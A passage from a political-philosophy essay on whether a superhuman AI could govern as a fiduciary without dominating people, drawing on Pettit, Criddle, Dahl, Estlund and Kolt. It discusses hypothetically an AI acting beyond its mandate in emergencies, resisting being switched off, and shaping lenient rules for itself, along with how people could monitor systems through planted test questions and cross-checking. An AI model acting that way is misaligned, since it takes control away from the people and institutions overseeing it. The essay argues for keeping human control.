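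But a more capable agent doesn't necessarily dominate a less capable one. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere at its own discretion, with little difficulty or danger. A superhuman system with no access to money, machinery or the police couldn't do that unless it talked someone into helping. How much access to give it is a matter of institutional design, so Rost is probably wrong to say that only new theory can help with domination.

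Criddle (2017) offers fiduciary theorists another reply, arguing in *Liberty in Loyalty* that the main purpose of the duty of loyalty is to stop entrusted power from becoming domination. This would explain why the traditional rule bars a trustee from profiting from a deal with the trust even if the deal does no harm. Alexander Boni-Saenz writes in a Jotwell review that republicans look at a fiduciary's capacity to interfere, while classical liberals look at how likely the interference is. If Criddle is right, a superhuman system with a strict duty of loyalty might hold great power over people without dominating them.

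A duty of loyalty probably could not prevent domination if nobody could enforce it. Criddle (2017), in *The Method In Fiduciary Law's Mixed Messages*, writes that loyalty's strict demands affirm that fiduciaries "formally lack authority to dominate" the people they serve. This gives those people a ground for complaint and tells everyone else whose side to take. But if a master promises in an empty room never to beat his slave, he can still do so with little difficulty or danger, and on Pettit's definition the slave is no freer than before. Criddle's own theory seems to need enforcement too, because he counts it in the theory's favour that it explains why courts undo a disloyal deal and take away the profit.

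Criddle's account of when courts should defer to fiduciaries makes the difficulty worse. He thinks a court should hold back when its own intervention would be more arbitrary than the fiduciary's decision. If someone has entrusted the fiduciary with discretion over a matter, the court should overturn only arbitrary or capricious decisions. If the fiduciary has no such discretion but knows more than the court, its view deserves respectful consideration. A superhuman system with a broad mandate would therefore get strong deference on nearly everything. Strong deference works for company directors because a judge can usually recognise a capricious decision. If she couldn't follow the system's reasons at all, she would be deferring without knowing whether its decision was capricious.

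Ordinary people would be in the same position. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether a state dominates its citizens. Someone who loses by a decision should have reason to think it was bad luck and need not reflect a will hostile or indifferent to her. If a system floods one of two valleys for a reservoir, a family there might accept the loss after a process in which they had an equal share of control. But if nobody can explain why the system chose their valley, its own assurance is their only evidence that it was not hostile to them.

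Engineers might one day build a system that cannot act against people. Its restraint would then not depend on its goodwill. Pettit thinks that only an agent's control can dominate, so the system would be more like a physical obstacle than a dominating agent. But whoever could alter the design would have the power to dominate people. That would probably be the developer, which people can at least sue in human courts.

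Some people deny that unused power makes people unfree. A classical liberal who cares only about the risk of interference could be satisfied with evidence that the risk is tiny, though someone would have to be able to evaluate that evidence. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that Niko Kolodny has also challenged the weight republicans give to non-domination. Kolodny would replace it with an ideal of non-subordination, under which the complaint is about being someone's inferior. That complaint might not apply to a system that nobody regards as a "someone". But Pettit quotes him as saying that this ideal entails avoiding "rule by a will other than one's own", so it would still count against any AI ruler that had a will.

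### Knowing best and being in charge

The American political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known modern case against "guardianship", or rule by people who know better than the rest, and devotes a chapter to it in *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989). In an earlier essay, Dahl writes that guardians would need the moral and practical knowledge to see how to achieve the public good, and the virtue to pursue it. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three arguments in Dahl: that ordinary people are as competent as any elite on moral questions, that an elite wouldn't act on its moral knowledge unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who the elite are. Shaveko rejects all three because he thinks governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of.

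Rost points out that a superhuman system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have, so opponents of guardianship would need another argument. This seems right for practical knowledge. For example, the system might know exactly how much water each reservoir would hold and which villages would flood in a wet year without a reservoir. It is less obvious that being good at hydrology would make it good at deciding what people in one valley may ask people in another to give up.

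Dahl's argument about identifying the elite holds up better. If several developers each offered a system and the systems disagreed about the reservoir, someone would have to decide which one was the expert. A system's own claim to be the expert couldn't settle this. If the people had to decide, the chosen system's authority would come at least partly from their choice.

The philosopher David Estlund would object even if everyone agreed which system was the expert. According to a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of these than others do. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that authority follows from expertise. He asked of anyone who knows best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), where he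 was arguing against the economist Bryan Caplan.

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that an expert's knowledge could justify her authority if her claim to expertise were generally acceptable, though it need not convince unreasonable people. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better justification for authority than "because there are more of us", at least when it is true. But the people who have to obey must be able to tell that it is true, and a large capability gap would make that hard.

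Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's orders are useful only if people can work out what she is telling them to do more easily than they can assess the reasons themselves. He also thinks people in a divided society will often have grounds to trust different experts, so no expert gets general authority over all of them. An AI system with a long public record might do better than human experts here, but only on subjects where people can read the record.

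Fox-Decent avoids the mistake Estlund describes, inferring authority from expertise, because he derives authority from a duty. But the uncle who collected rent for two children couldn't answer Estlund's question about what gave him authority by saying that he owed them loyalty, or by showing that he was a highly skilled landlord.

Estlund's point also supports people's right to direct AI agents, since that right doesn't depend on knowing best either. The retired teacher knows less about bonds than her agent does, but it is still her money. Jason Brennan, who defends giving more power to the well informed, might disagree in some other cases. He claims, roughly, that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. In a passage that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan begins his reply to Estlund by distinguishing his view from the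 claim that expertise is enough to justify power.

This isn't a problem in the teacher's case, because her mistakes mostly cost her own money. It is more of a problem with a minister whose order to switch off a system could leave a city without water. But the natural remedy for an incompetent minister is to give somebody competent the power to switch the system off. His incompetence doesn't give the system a right to keep running against everyone's wishes.

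### Law for unequal parties

A defender of the fiduciary model could fairly say that Rost objects to the kind of inequality the model is meant to address. Fiduciary law exists because some people know much more than those who depend on them. *Fiduciary-isms* (Yeager, 2017) describes its aim as cancelling out imbalances of power, and gives the example of lawyers, who must pursue their clients' interests because they know so much more law. If inequality defeated the model, it would not work for lawyers and their clients either.

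That is a good reply to the objection that the beneficiary must be the fiduciary's equal. But a client who knows no law can successfully sue her solicitor because the judge and the witnesses who explain what a competent solicitor would have done are also lawyers. The remedy relies on people with the solicitor's expertise, and a system more capable than every human has no human equals to testify against it.

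Institutions can do more than the people in them, which helps defenders of the model. Probably no single engineer understands every part of a modern airliner, but a regulator can certify the plane because many people each check a part they do understand. A court can also spend a year reconstructing what a trustee did in an afternoon. Rost discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that a diverse group can outperform any individual expert by deliberating. He reasonably doubts that we can assume the same result against a mind unlike any in the group. Still, a gap is not necessarily radical just because no individual can follow the system's work.

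AI may weaken those same institutions. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it. Some American judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and a Brazilian city used it to draft legislation in 2023. An agent that helped write the rules for its own conduct could make them lenient. When Anthropic wrote the "constitution" that guides its Claude models, it listed several Claude models among the contributors. Similarly, a court would have little independence from an AI system if it used that system to read the evidence against it. Kolt calls it "dizzyingly circular" to control agents through laws and institutions that those agents shape.

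Kolt also gives fiduciary theorists a reason, consistent with their own theory, to limit such a system. He worries that AI agents could change rules faster than people can learn them, write judgments that nobody understands, or demand precautions that no human could take. In his view, rules that adapted in real time, without the generality and publicity that law needs, would no longer be law but an exercise of arbitrary power. Fox-Decent describes authority to secure people's equal freedom under law, so a system that governed by such rules would exceed that authority, even if the results were excellent. It would have to issue rules that people could know and follow, which would let them judge the rules even if they could not always judge the reasons for them.

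### Keeping the mandate small

People could also give a superhuman system only tasks whose results they can check. Pettit's theory allows for this, since he would let governments appoint unelected authorities to handle restricted matters such as official statistics or interest rates, as long as these authorities are transparent and accountable. He thinks the public interest in such areas is usually clear enough to hold the authorities to it, and that elections would only tempt them to please their supporters.

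Rost's three example domains differ in how easily people could check the system's work. If it reports that a state has built a secret uranium plant in breach of a treaty, inspectors can visit the site. If it reports nothing, that is harder to check, but governments could test it by hiding harmless decoys. If it warns of a threat to human survival and a government spends billions on precautions, nobody may learn whether the precautions worked or the threat was imaginary. If it divides the cost of a joint project among states, anyone can see whether each state has paid, but not whether the shares were fair. Fiduciary authority looks defensible for verifying the treaty but doubtful for warnings that nobody can test, although the system could still advise on those threats.

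The limits also have to last, and Rost describes three ways they might erode. Legislatures that see the system do well may give it further tasks, each by a proper vote. In an emergency, the system may act outside its mandate, and governments may approve this afterwards because it worked. And a system that manages water will soon face questions about farming, trade and housing, because water policy affects all three. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, rules for emergencies agreed in advance, and an independent body to rule on where the mandate ends.

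His example from the European Union is not encouraging. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a draft regulation on the right to collective action exceeded the EU's proper role. That was enough to force the Commission to review the draft, which it then withdrew. But the objections probably mattered less than the draft's lack of political support among the member states' governments, which the Commission gave as its reason. The rules would have let it proceed with the draft despite the objections.

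Even fairly strong limits can fail over a long period. If the limits on a system's mandate had a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that they would last 20 years would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. People would be more likely to keep the limits if they valued something besides good results. Rost points out that communities may want to govern themselves even when a higher authority would do it better. A town that prefers its own slightly worse bus timetable has a reason to refuse the system's help that doesn't weaken as the system improves.

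### Several systems instead of one

Rost considers a single system because it is the simplest case. He thinks several systems with different objectives would probably have to check one another. No single system could then act unchecked, and a failure in one would not necessarily cause the others to fail.

How well this works depends on how different the systems are. Kolt expects most AI agents to run on a handful of base models, so agents that look different may make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions and are each wrong 10% of the time. In the middle column below, their mistakes are independent. In the last column, a shared flaw makes both get the same 5% of questions wrong, and their other mistakes are independent.

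| | Independent mistakes | A shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The systems disagree | 18% | 9.5% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 5.3% |
| They are wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The systems with the shared flaw agree more often, so their agreement is weaker evidence that their answers are correct. An overseer who couldn't evaluate the answers herself might see fewer disagreements and conclude that both systems had improved. She could plant test questions, as the auditor planted breaches, but only on subjects where somebody knows the answers.

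She would also have to decide what to do when the systems disagreed. If she can check the disputed point, she may be able to settle it without understanding everything else, just as a judge with no medical training can decide which of two doctors misread an X-ray once a third has enlarged it. If she can't check it, she is choosing between the systems by how convincing they sound.

Several systems could also restrain one another without giving people any control. Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share in controlling the state, so mutual control among the state's parts would not satisfy him. A slave whose two masters watch each other may be treated better than a slave with one master, but he is not free. To be more than a well-treated ward of the systems, a population would need its own courts and officials, with enough understanding to decide some of the disputes and enough practical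 independence to dismiss all the systems at once.
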